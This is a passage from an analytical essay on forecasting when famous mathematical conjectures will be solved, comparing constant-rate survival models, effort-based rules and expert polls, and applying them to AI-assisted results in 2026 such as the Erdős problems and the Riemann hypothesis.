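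Both results are about a hundred years, but Hisano and Sornette's is an average and AI Impacts' is a half-life, which is shorter than the average for an exponential curve. Hisano and Sornette's rate of 0.01 per year implies a half-life of 69 years. AI Impacts' half-life implies an average of 169 years and about a 0.6% chance of being solved each year. Both lists came from Wikipedia, so the gap probably reflects how much the estimate depends on the choice of conjectures and method.

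### Which conjectures people remember

Counting the problems that are still open does not account for conjectures that never reached Wikipedia's list. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) collected conjectures from new mathematics papers, most of them posted between early February and late June 2026. After they used AI models to filter out conjectures that were not really open, 1,924 remained. Wikipedia's list had about 160 in 2012, dating back centuries.

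A conjecture that somebody settles within a month rarely becomes famous. When Jenne and colleagues gave AI models 200 random conjectures from their collection, the models proposed counterexamples to 70, some as simple as a graph with five vertices. No expert checked these, and some work only because the conjecture was carelessly worded, so they don't refute what its author meant. Still, many ordinary conjectures probably stay open only until someone tries the standard examples. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a review of papers that used AI in mathematics, lists 329 open problems with a known date, and few of the 36 that were first posed in 2026 will ever appear on a list of famous conjectures.

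Hisano and Sornette found direct signs that their list was missing cases. If the number of new conjectures grows by 2% a year, most conjectures are young, which limits how many old ones a complete list can contain. Their list had more old open conjectures than this limit allows. They concluded that it was missing many conjectures with waits of between a few years and a few decades, so they tried leaving out all waits under 20 years. The rest then fitted, apart from the four longest waits. Leaving out the shorter waits makes the curve more consistent, but the resulting rate applies only to conjectures that have already stayed open for 20 years.

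Fame can distort the estimate in either direction. Bergal suggests that people are more likely to remember an old conjecture if it was solved, which makes waits look shorter. Very hard conjectures may also be more notable, which makes waits look longer. If Wikipedia had left out half of the solved conjectures, the true numbers in 2012 would have been 120 solved and 84 open, and the yearly chance of a solution would have been 2.9% instead of 1.4%. Larger catalogues would help a little. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a catalogue of 3,084 problems, of which 1,307 come from the Kourovka notebook, a long-running collection of questions in group theory. But a larger catalogue helps only if its compilers added each problem before they knew how long it would stay open.

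The number of mathematicians has also grown. A reply in *New Scientist* in February 2011 criticized Arbesman and Courtland for treating past centuries like the present, when there are now far more mathematicians, with computers and the internet. Very few people could have worked on a conjecture from 1750 during its first century. Every point at the far end of a survival curve comes from conjectures like that, so the curve partly measures how mathematics was done at the time. Hisano and Sornette used world population as a proxy for the number of mathematicians, which they admitted probably understates the growth.

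### The 41% for P versus NP

Despite these doubts, Hisano and Sornette's best guess was that P versus NP had a 41% chance of being solved by 2024. They thought this showed that the earlier estimate of 50% was optimistic but roughly right. However, their own model gives a much lower chance than 41%.

With a constant hazard rate r, the chance of a solution within t years is 1 − e^(−rt). If r is 0.01, the chance of a solution in the 53 years from 1971 to 2024 is 41%. But the problem was still unsolved in 2012, so the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 years was 1 − e^(−0.12), or 11%.

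The 41% is too high because it includes the chance of a solution before 2012, when everybody knew by then that the problem was still open. In 1971, the model implied a 34% chance of a solution by 2012 and a further 7.5% chance of one between 2012 and 2024. The right calculation divides the 7.5% by the 66% chance that the problem would still be open in 2012, which gives 11%. Similarly, someone about to roll a die ten times has an 84% chance of getting at least one 1, but after nine failures the chance is only 1/6.

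We can catch this mistake by changing the start date. If the rate were constant and known, the 2012 forecast would not depend on when the problem was posed, but counting from Gödel's letter instead of Cook's paper changes it from 41% to 49%.

Hisano and Sornette say that their figure also allows for the growing number of mathematicians. They don't show the calculation, so it is worth checking whether growth could account for the difference:

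| Way of applying the 1% rate | Chance of a solution by 2024 |
|---|---|
| Constant, counting from 1956 | 49% |
| Constant, counting from 1971 | 41% |
| Constant, counting from 2012 | 11% |
| 1% in 2012 and growing by 2% a year, counting from 2012 | 13% |
| 1% in 1971 and growing by 2% a year, counting from 2012 | 27% |

A forecaster in 2012 who assumed growth of 2% a year would not get anywhere near 41%, but the simple count from 1971 gives exactly that figure, so it is very probably the source. Arbesman and Courtland may have made the same mistake, since they would have got 50% by 2024 if half of their 18 problems had taken less than 53 years and they had counted from 1971.

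P versus NP was still open on November 28, 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) described it as unsettled after 55 years. This is only slight evidence about which forecast was better. An 11% chance of a solution by 2024 implied an 89% chance of none, and a 41% chance implied 59%, so the outcome favours the lower forecast by about three to two. The case against the 41% rests on the arithmetic, which anyone could have checked in 2012.

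### What a steady rate means for one problem

A set of very different problems can produce an exponential survival curve, so the curve doesn't show that every famous conjecture has about a 1% chance of being solved each year.

Imagine a large batch of conjectures from a single year. On average they have a 1% chance of being solved in the first year, but they differ enormously. For one in ten the chance is above 2.7%, and for another one in ten it is below 0.016%. Now suppose that the chance for each conjecture grows by 2% a year because more mathematicians are working. As the easy conjectures are solved, the average chance among the rest falls. The growing workforce pushes it up again. If the starting chances follow a particular pattern (a gamma distribution with shape ½ and mean 0.01), the two effects cancel exactly. The share of conjectures still open after t years is

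(1 + (e^(0.02t) − 1))^(−1/2) = e^(−0.01t),

which is the curve for a constant rate of 1%.

After a century, each conjecture in this batch that is still open is more than seven times as likely to be solved in the next year as it was at the start. The average annual chance among the open conjectures is still 1% because nearly all the easy ones have been solved. Their average chance of being solved in the next 12 years is 11%, the same as if each had a constant 1% chance every year. But the chance is above 31% for one in ten of them and below 0.2% for another one in ten.

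Someone who knows only that a conjecture is famous and still open can therefore use the 11% without knowing which account is true. But the survival curve doesn't include information about the particular problem, so it gives no reason to keep that figure after learning some. In the case of P ≠ NP, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic relative, VP ≠ VNP, on November 23, 2026. Researchers had considered VP ≠ VNP a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

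The two accounts also lead to different forecasts if the workforce stops growing. The yearly chance would stay at 1% with identical dice, but in the mixed batch the average chance would start to fall and reach 0.5% after fifty years.

Lipton and Regan compare Gott's formula with a constant 1% chance of being solved each year. For a conjecture that is 87 years old, both give about a 75% chance of staying open another 29 years. The forecasts diverge as conjectures get older, and at 300 years Gott's formula gives an 86% chance of another fifty years, while the constant rate gives 61%. Lipton and Regan conclude that at least one of the two arguments must fail. Steady growth in the number of mathematicians may explain the conflict, since it would make Gott's formula fail. The Lindy effect disappears when the yearly chance of a solution grows exponentially. But Bergal warns that the far end of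 the curve is based on few conjectures, so we can't tell from the data what happens at 300 years.

In *Our Thoughts on P=NP* (2020), Regan went further, saying that P versus NP had been open so long that it was leaving the range where other conjectures could help predict anything. That seems too pessimistic for a problem then 49 to 64 years old, since he and Lipton had just found that the 1% curve fitted well past 100 years.

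A list fixed in advance gives a fairer test of these rates. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven unsolved problems, including P versus NP and the Riemann hypothesis. By the summer of 2026, the expected number of solutions was 1.6 at 1% a year and one with AI Impacts' half-life. Mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Seven problems are too few to choose between the two rates, but both fit those 26 years reasonably well. Then solutions to two more problems appeared within three months. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) dates its statement on the Navier–Stokes problem to September 10 and the announcement about the Riemann hypothesis to November 20. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of two or more solutions among the six remaining problems in three months was about one in ten thousand.

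## Counting effort instead of years

A forecaster who gives every quarter the same chance of a solution assumes that each quarter contains the same amount of work. That assumption was poor for the autumn of 2026, when AI companies were using their newest models to work on famous conjectures.

A year of failure is evidence only in proportion to the work done in it. Of the 1,000 problems from earlier, half had a 10% chance of being solved each year and half had a 1% chance. Thirty years of failure lowered the forecaster's estimate from 5.5% to 1.5%, assuming researchers worked equally hard every year. If they had done only one year's worth of work in those thirty years, the estimate for the next year's worth of work would have fallen only to 5.3%. If they had done thirty years' worth of work in one year and failed, the estimate should have fallen to 1.5% after that single year.

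### Problems of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, built a forecasting rule on this idea in a series of essays for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He assumes that each problem has a difficulty D, and that researchers get nothing until they have put in D units of work, at which point they solve it. For problems such as fusion power, he thinks we don't know D even to the nearest factor of ten. His rough test for this much uncertainty is that no range from X to 10X seems more than 30% likely to contain D.

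Somebody that ignorant has little reason to favour a difficulty between 1,000 and 2,000 researcher-years over one between 10,000 and 20,000. Cotton-Barratt therefore spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, from the smallest plausible difficulty x to the largest y. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is then

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x),

which means that every doubling of total effort is equally likely to bring success.

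Suppose a problem could take anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years to solve, and each doubling of effort within that range is equally likely to bring the solution. The range contains about 13 doublings, so each had a 7.5% chance at the start. Researchers have now spent 10,000 researcher-years without success, which rules out the first half of the doublings. Between six and seven remain, and the next one has a chance of ln 2 / ln 100, or about 15%, of bringing the solution.

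Failure so far has doubled the chance that the next doubling of total effort will solve the problem, because under these assumptions the solution must come before total effort reaches 1,000,000 researcher-years. But that doubling would take another 10,000 researcher-years, while the first took only 100. The chance that one more researcher-year will solve the problem has therefore fallen from about 1 in 900 to about 1 in 46,000.

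How long it takes to reach that 15% chance depends on how many people are working on the problem. With 400 researchers, the next doubling of effort takes 25 years, and the chance of a solution in the coming year is 0.9%. With 4,000, it takes two and a half years, and the chance for the coming year is 7.3%. Both cases start from the same record of 10,000 researcher-years of failure. The length of that record in years doesn't affect the calculation, since 100 people could have done the work in a century, or 5,000 people in two years.

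The 15% depends on the guess at the largest plausible difficulty. It would be 30% with a ceiling of 100,000 researcher-years and 10% with a ceiling of ten million. (*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a later essay that uses the same idea, takes 10% per doubling as its baseline.) Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no ceiling. In that version, the chance of success from the next unit of work is α/z, and the constant α has to come from experience with other problems. Gott's formula is this version with α = 1 and years in place of work.

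The Pareto version could also explain why mathematicians have solved famous conjectures at a steady rate. If total effort grows by 2% a year, it doubles every 35 years, however old the problem is. With α = ½, the chance of a solution is then 1% every year. The mathematics is the same as for the mixed batch of conjectures in the previous section, where a growing workforce exactly offset the loss of the easy cases. On this account, the yearly rate is steady because effort grows steadily, and it should change if that growth changes.

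Cotton-Barratt names several cases where his even spread is wrong. A project may include a long routine part that nobody can skip, which rules out low difficulties. Researchers may already know a slow method that is certain to work, which caps the difficulty and puts a lot of probability just below the cap. Sometimes they can also see that no solution is coming this month, whatever the formula gives. Progress on some parts of a problem may also be worth little, because nearly all of the difficulty may be in one remaining part.

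Support for the rule comes from whole fields. If a field's problems are spread evenly across the orders of magnitude of difficulty, and researchers solve the easier ones first, each doubling of total effort should yield about the same number of solutions. Exponentially growing effort should then produce results at a constant pace. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a constant pace while resources grow exponentially. He also notes that US regulators have approved new drugs at a roughly constant rate despite exponentially rising spending, though he grants that the shortage of easy targets may not be the only cause. Both examples fit the rule, but they are averages over many problems, so they don't reduce the uncertainty about how difficult any single problem is.

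### Three ways of counting for AGI

Davidson's forecast for AGI shows how much the choice of unit can matter. When he counted calendar years, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4%. He then counted researchers, treating each 4% growth in their number as one attempt because the number of researchers in a scientific field typically grows by about 4% a year. Like Cotton-Barratt, he counted proportional increases in effort, which allows for diminishing returns.

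AI was growing faster than that. Davidson used the number of published papers to estimate its growth at 11% a year, which makes 2.75 attempts per calendar year. Applied to the whole period since 1956, that rate gives 176 failed attempts by the end of 2020 and 44 more attempts by the end of 2036. With a first-attempt chance of 1/300, his formula gives 44/(300 + 176 + 44 − 1), or 8.5%, close to his own figure of 8%. The faster rate raises the forecast overall because the extra future attempts increase it by more than the extra past failures reduce it.

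To measure effort in computation, he assumed that 1% more researchers helped about as much as 5% more computation, so a 20% increase in computation counted as one attempt. The 5% came from an analysis of a single image-classification task, and he called the argument for it merely suggestive. He also tried two comparisons with biology. In one, he assumed a 50% chance of AGI by the time developers had used as much computation on one system as a human brain performs in its first thirty years. In the other, he assumed the same chance by the time they had used as much as evolution needed to produce the brain. Because he expected computation to grow very quickly, his central estimate rose to 15%, within a range of 2% to 22%.

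His overall figure of 8% is a weighted average that gives 30% to each of the three ways of counting and 10% to AGI being impossible. He set those weights by intuition. The central estimate varied almost fourfold depending on what he counted, even though the 64 years of failure were the same throughout.

### The Erdős problems

Mathematics provides a test because the effort going into open problems jumped in 2025 and 2026. Nobody has measured the jump directly, but *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* found that the share of new mathematics papers disclosing substantive mathematical help from AI rose from 1.39% in March 2026 to 14.09% in the first twenty days of August.

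Much of the early AI effort went into the Erdős problems, and some of the first to be solved had stayed open because few people had worked on them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Problem 397 had appeared in a 2012 exam used to choose China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Problem 728, which two amateurs solved with GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, was open but minor, and known methods were enough to solve it. A problem like this is almost new when measured by effort, however long it has been open. If mathematicians have spent a few days on it in total, an AI model can double that effort many times in an afternoon.

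A few groups have published how many problems they tried as well as how many they solved:

| Group and date | Problems tried | Newly solved | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 | 4 | Not given |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | A few hundred dollars per problem |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, best model | 68 | 2 | Up to $300 per problem |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, further attempts included | 68 | 5 | More than $220,000 in total |

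DeepMind's January team also found nine solutions that were already in print, according to Quanta Magazine. Adding these to the four new ones gives 13 out of 700, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that this is not a success rate for proofs, because it mixes solving with searching the literature and assumes that problems labelled "open" are open. Leaving out the nine gives four new solutions among at most 691 open problems, a rate of about 0.6%. The count of nine from May should be lowered too. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that it refers to nine formal statements drawn from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved.

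Adamczewski and Bloom's own 68 conjectures were harder, because Bloom chose ones whose solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. With further attempts, the pair spent about eleven times as much money and got two and a half times as many solutions. Cotton-Barratt's rule predicts this sort of diminishing return, but five solutions are too few to fit a curve to, and they varied the set-up as well as the budget. The other 63 conjectures stayed open, and all 172 of the model's complete attempts at 56 of them failed.

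### Three famous conjectures

Neglect does not explain the larger results of 2026. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. The problem was famous in its field and the subject of many papers. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a counterexample, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem.

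Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, so much of the work on it was presumably aimed at proving something false. Eighty years of failed attempts to prove it are therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to find a counterexample. Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* presents an economic model of a solver who splits a fixed budget of effort among approaches of unknown quality. In this model, a failure can mean either that the idea was bad or that the problem is hard. The more the past work was concentrated on one idea, the less we can learn about the problem from its failure.

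The Jacobian conjecture, which the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, was disproved in much the same way. It concerns rules that use only polynomials to turn one point in space into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a rule stretches space around each point. Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same everywhere and not zero, the rule never sends two points to the same place. On July 19, 2026, 87 years after Keller posed the conjecture, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample found with Claude. It is a rule in three dimensions whose determinant is −2 everywhere but which sends three different points to the same place. Checking a counterexample can take minutes, and other people had verified this one by the next morning, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*.

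The Riemann hypothesis was true and needed a proof, so it better shows how much work it takes to end a stall. Alpöge's note lists 20 dated steps from October 6 to November 16, Xataka reports. These six weeks cover only the last stretch of the work, though they are often quoted as the time the proof took. Alpöge described months of work with Claude, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), and Newsbricks' *Anthropic Claude Solved the 167-Year-Old Riemann Hypothesis* adds that he had prepared for years. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis in August, though the attempt produced a proof that more than two-thirds of the zeros in question lie where Riemann expected them all to be. The successful argument also started from a method that Sergei Stepanov had used in 1969 on a similar statement in a simpler setting, according to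 Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

The machine-written draft of the argument from the six weeks runs to more than 250,000 pages, which a mathematician writing three pages every day would need about 228 years to produce. Machine drafts can be very wordy, so the page count doesn't measure how much thinking the proof required, but it does show that counting weeks is a poor way to measure the work done in them.

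Many problems stayed unsolved through the same surge. In August 2026, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reported that AI had solved none of the problems in the two hardest categories of Epoch AI's collection of open problems. Bloom's website still listed more open problems than solved ones that month, and P versus NP remained open at the end of November.

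### Whether age predicted which problems fell

The few comparisons available do not suggest that older problems were less likely to be solved. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, was solved before P versus NP, from 1971. Of Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 conjectures, five were solved, including Erdős Problem 1, which asks how tightly one can pack whole numbers if every subset must have a different sum. Erdős posed it in 1931, and it was probably his oldest problem still open. The 68 conjectures come from 65 problems, so if the five had been drawn at random, the chance that the oldest would be among them was 1 in 13. This single case is mild evidence against the idea that the oldest problems are the hardest.

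Lists of solved problems are weaker evidence than they seem. Of the 329 dated problems in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, 92, or 28%, were from before 2000. If 28% of all the problems people tried were that old, age made no difference, but if the share was 60%, old problems were much harder to solve. The papers are not enough to tell which is true, because people seldom write one about a problem on which they made no progress. The labels are also unreliable. The review's table of the oldest solved problems begins with the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, dated 1913, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948.

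To answer the question, somebody would have to fix a list of open problems in advance and record when each was posed, how much work people had already done on it, and how much work went into every later attempt, including the failures. The earlier work matters because older problems have usually had more of it, so comparing problems by age alone would confuse age with effort. Parts of such a record exist. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) collects open problems and updates their status. It has already moved four to the solved list in 2026 and removed another because its answer was in the literature. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* requires that even problems in its lowest category be at least ten years old and that at least two independent teams have worked on them, which is a crude record of effort. But the most impressive results have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about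 the experiments behind them, as Epoch AI notes.

The list would also have to be long. If AI solved 5% of the older problems and 10% of the newer ones, a study would need roughly 430 problems of each kind to detect the difference reliably. Adamczewski and Bloom's list has 68 problems in all.

### What a unit of effort buys

The obvious objection to counting effort is that nobody knows how much there has been. Researchers don't log the hours they spend on a conjecture, and they never publish many of their failures. It is also unclear whose work to include. Stepanov's method from 1969 turned out to be a starting point for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although he wasn't working on that proof at the time.

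This kind of error has a fairly small effect on the results of Cotton-Barratt's rule. Suppose the true effort in the example was 30,000 researcher-years and the forecaster counted only 10,000. The chance of success in the next doubling is then 20%, rather than the 15% the forecaster calculated. If the forecaster also missed two-thirds of the people now working on the problem, the doubling time is still 25 years, because both counts are too low by the same factor. Most forecasters could accept errors of that size, given how uncertain the range of difficulties already is.

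New tools are a more serious problem, since they change what a unit of effort can achieve. When Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI models on equal budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved Problems 74 and 126, while the others, including models only slightly older, solved nothing. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because in repeated trials Astra solved Problem 74 six times out of six and Problem 126 four times out of four.

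A forecaster can try to convert a new tool into an equivalent number of researchers. In the example with 400 researchers and 10,000 researcher-years already spent, a tool that makes everyone ten times as productive raises the chance of a solution in the coming year from 0.9% to 7.3%. If it makes them a hundred times as productive, the chance is 35%, and at a thousand times it is 81%. The forecast then depends mainly on how good the tool is, which no single number describes. For example, Astra solved Problem 74 for $47, but most of the other conjectures on the list remained unsolved after every attempt.

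Counting effort works best when the workforce grows by a few percent a year and its methods change slowly. Even then it is better than counting years, because decades of neglect don't count as decades of failure. But someone forecasting in 2025 when the unit-distance problem would be solved would have needed to know what the next year's AI models could do. They could not have learned that from even a perfect record of eighty years of human work on the problem.

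## What experts forecast shortly before solutions came

People who know a field in detail might be able to judge how near a solution is without counting years or effort. Around 1919 David Hilbert, one of the leading mathematicians of the time, tried this with three famous problems in a lecture at Göttingen. He said that there had recently been much progress on the Riemann hypothesis and that he hoped to live to see it proved. Fermat's Last Theorem says that the cube of a positive whole number is never the sum of two other such cubes, and likewise for every higher power. Hilbert said that it seemed to need entirely new methods, but that the youngest people in the room might live to see a proof. The third problem was to prove that the number 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it does not solve any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Mathematicians believed that it was, but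 Hilbert said that nobody in the hall would live to see a proof.

The problems were solved in the opposite order. In 1929 Aleksandr Gelfond proved that a family of similar numbers is transcendental, and Carl Ludwig Siegel, who had heard the lecture as a student, soon extended the method to 2^√2. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, when someone who was eighteen at Hilbert's lecture would have been about 93. The Riemann hypothesis lasted until 2026, 83 years after Hilbert's death.

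The story depends on Siegel's memory. Cosgrave's *Hilbert's seventh problem. Gelfond, Schneider* quotes it from Constance Reid's biography of Hilbert, which came out half a century after the lecture and dates it to both 1919 and 1920. Siegel had good reason to remember a forecast that his own work refuted, but he may have made it more striking over the years. Even if he remembered it perfectly, three problems are a small test, because a random ranking would be exactly backwards one time in six.

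### Wright, Rutherford and Fermi

In a speech in Paris in November 1908, Wilbur Wright said that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. In a 1912 court deposition, Wilbur remembered the forecast as "not within our lifetime", and in Fred Kelly's 1943 biography, which Orville authorized, it is a thousand years. All three accounts date from long after the event. They agree that Wilbur came home discouraged from a summer of poor glider tests, but they differ on how long he thought flight would take.

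If Wilbur Wright did say in 1901 that flight was fifty years away, he was wrong by a factor of about twenty, though few people then knew more about flying machines. The brothers' gliders had produced much less lift than they expected from the published figures. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, measured the lift of many wing shapes, and had better figures by the end of the year. Wilbur had been discouraged largely by an error that he could correct within months.

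Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association in September 1933. *The Times* reported the next day that he had said anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that uranium atoms could be split in December 1938, and the first nuclear reactor ran four years later.

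Historians disagree about what Rutherford meant. In the *Times* report, the remark follows a description of experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms, which he called a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy. He was right, since nearly all the protons missed, and reactors do not work that way. On this reading, he was dismissing one method, and later writers turned the remark into a forecast about all of them. The historian John Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford took atomic energy more seriously than he admitted in public, and had privately advised a senior British official to keep an eye on it. Rutherford gave no date in either case, so we cannot say how many years off he was.

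The physicist Leo Szilard said that Rutherford's remark had irritated him into thinking of a nuclear chain reaction. He also reported that Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi about a chain reaction in early 1939, soon after news of the splitting of uranium reached the United States. Fermi called it a "remote possibility", and when Rabi asked what he meant, he said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Fermi started the first reactor in December 1942.

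Szilard recorded this conversation years later. Fermi's estimate of ten per cent may have been sensible, though some retellings describe him as 90% confident that a chain reaction was impossible and treat this as a blunder. At the time, nobody had measured whether a splitting uranium atom releases enough neutrons to split others. Fermi was also estimating whether a chain reaction could work at all, rather than how long it would take to build one.

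A similar story about the Riemann hypothesis already exists in two versions. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports that Terence Tao said in October 2026 that a solution could not be expected before 2050. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces a list of failed predictions that quotes Tao as saying "maybe 2050". The proof came about five weeks after the forecast. "Maybe 2050" is a guess with a wide margin and, unlike the newspaper's version, doesn't rule out an earlier solution.

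### Three polls on P versus NP

A forecast written down in advance avoids this problem. In *The P=?NP Poll* (2002), Gasarch asked 100 people, mostly theoretical computer scientists, when P versus NP would be settled. He repeated the poll ten years later in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74*, and again in 2019 for *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*.

| | 2002 | 2012 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
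| People who replied | 100 | 152 | 124 |
| People with a view on the date | 79 | 144 | 124 |
| Expected an answer before 2020 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| 2020–2039 | 23 | 35 | 46 |
| 2040–2059 | 17 | 15 | 23 |
| 2060–2099 | 5 | 28 | 12 |
| Before 2100, as a share of those with a view | 78% | 56% | 68% |
| Middle answer | 2030s | 2060s to 2080s | 2050s |

Among respondents with a view, those in 2002 were the most hopeful about an answer before 2100. Gasarch's figures of 62% for 2002, 53% for 2012 and 66% for 2019 make 2019 look the most hopeful because he divides by everybody who replied, including 21 people in 2002 who gave no date. His published counts also do not quite add up, which is why the middle answer for 2012 is so vague.

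Between 2002 and 2019 the median answer moved from the late 2030s to the early 2050s, so respondents expected to wait about 35 years both times. Forecasters should keep predicting the same wait if the waiting time is memoryless, meaning that the years already spent don't affect how many remain, so the later date doesn't necessarily show a failure to learn. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gave this reason in 2019 when he said he would "always say 50 years in the future". In 2002 he had named 2050, and added that the solution might come in 5 years or 500. Under Gott's formula, the median estimate of the remaining wait equals the problem's age, so it should have risen from 31 years to 48, a larger increase than the respondents' answers showed.

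Different people answered each time, though. Only 28 took part in both of the first two polls, and Gasarch replaced email with a web form for the third. Comparing the same person's answers across polls is safer. David Barrington said 2030 in the first poll and 2040 in the second. Clyde Kruskal said 2036 in 2002 and kept to it in 2019 "so that I can be wrong only once".

All the forecasts in these polls that have proved wrong so far predicted a solution too early. In 2002, seventeen people expected an answer before 2020, including Juris Hartmanis, a founder of the field, who expected it within about ten years. Jeff Hirst remembered telling a colleague in the mid-1980s that the problem would be solved by 1990 "for sure". Paul Beame recalled a 1986 magazine article in which two well-known researchers expected an answer by 2000. Stephen Fenner was arguably the best early forecaster. In 2002 he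 offered to bet $5,000 that nobody would solve the problem within five years, $1,000 on ten years and $500 on twenty, and he would have won all three bets.

### The expert panel and the markets

Forecasts about AI and famous mathematical problems erred the other way. The best documented come from a panel of 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In the summer of 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the six open Millennium Prize problems. The median estimates were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave estimates above 81% and another quarter gave estimates below 30%.

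The answer is yes only if the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports a solution found either by AI or by people who testify that AI helped substantially. If people found it with AI's help, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that the AI-assisted part was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

A forecaster could have reached the 60% without knowing anything about AI. If each of six problems has a 1% chance of being solved every year, roughly the historical rate for famous conjectures, the chance that at least one is solved is 13% by the end of 2027, 28% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. The experts' medians were at or slightly below these figures. They counted only solutions in which AI had helped, so they expected AI to become important in mathematics, but they do not seem to have expected it to make solutions come much faster.

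Within sixteen months AI had helped to solve two of the six. The same study had also put the question to members of the public, many of whom had records from earlier forecasting studies. Those with worse records tended to expect faster progress on the Millennium problems. The correlation was weak, but people with better records were not more accurate on this question.

Online forecasts were similar, though their rules differ so much that the same event can make some right and others wrong. On Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires that the AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the result. Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* uses a list from Wikipedia and requires AI to have done more than 90% of the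 work. Its rules also let the organizer treat a proof as a collaboration if it relies essentially on something a human wrote less than three months earlier. Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* accepts any kind of author but requires publication in a prestigious journal. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* depends only on whether the Clay Institute announces a prize.

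| Forecast | Made in | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | February 2026 | Published proof of the Riemann hypothesis by 2028 | 25% |
| Manifold | April 2026 | AI solves one of 129 conjectures before 2027 | 29% |
| Metaculus | June 2026 | AI alone solves a Millennium problem before 2030 | 26.5% |
| Solflare | June 2026 | Clay Institute awards a prize before 2027 | 3% |

The 3% may well prove right, although the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem were both solved in 2026. According to MathWorld, the institute called the Navier–Stokes problem "apparently" settled in September but awarded no prize. It awarded the prize for the Poincaré conjecture in 2010, after Grigori Perelman had proved it in 2002 and 2003. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that the institute's president told the BBC "We haven't decided" when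 asked about a prize for the Riemann hypothesis. The list of 129 conjectures includes the Riemann hypothesis and the Jacobian conjecture, but a mathematician worked with Claude on both, so someone has to judge whether Claude did 90% of the work. Another Manifold market put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem at 27%. The deadline in its title is the end of 2028, but the market closes at the end of 2027.

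The Metaculus forecast for an AI working alone had become more pessimistic. The estimated chance of success before 2030 fell from 39.3% in January 2025, with 14 forecasters, to 26.5% by June 2026, with 17. On the Riemann hypothesis, users' forecast dates were moving earlier, but too slowly. A November 2025 copy of *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, a question that the user isinlor opened in 2020, shows a median date of December 2059 for a proof. Mowshowitz reports that the date was in the 2040s in July 2026 and had reached 2035 just before the proof appeared. He adds that many users do not update their entries, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier than 2035.

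### What one surprise says about a forecaster

If an expert gives an event a 10% chance, we can learn little about her judgment from whether that one event happens, because she has already said that it may. If she gives a 10% chance to each of twenty unrelated events and judges such chances well, about two of them should happen. If six or more do, she was either very unlucky (the chance is about 1%) or too sceptical.

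The solution should still lower our trust in the expert. A rival might have put the chance of an AI-assisted solution by 2027 at 50%, five times her estimate. If we were 90% confident beforehand that she understood the matter better than he did, we should now be about 64% confident, which still favors her.

The panel's organizers plan to score such forecasts by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 10% forecast scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. Someone whose 10% estimates are accurate averages 0.09, and would do worse by saying 0% or 30% instead. The method therefore rewards honest estimates, but only over many questions.

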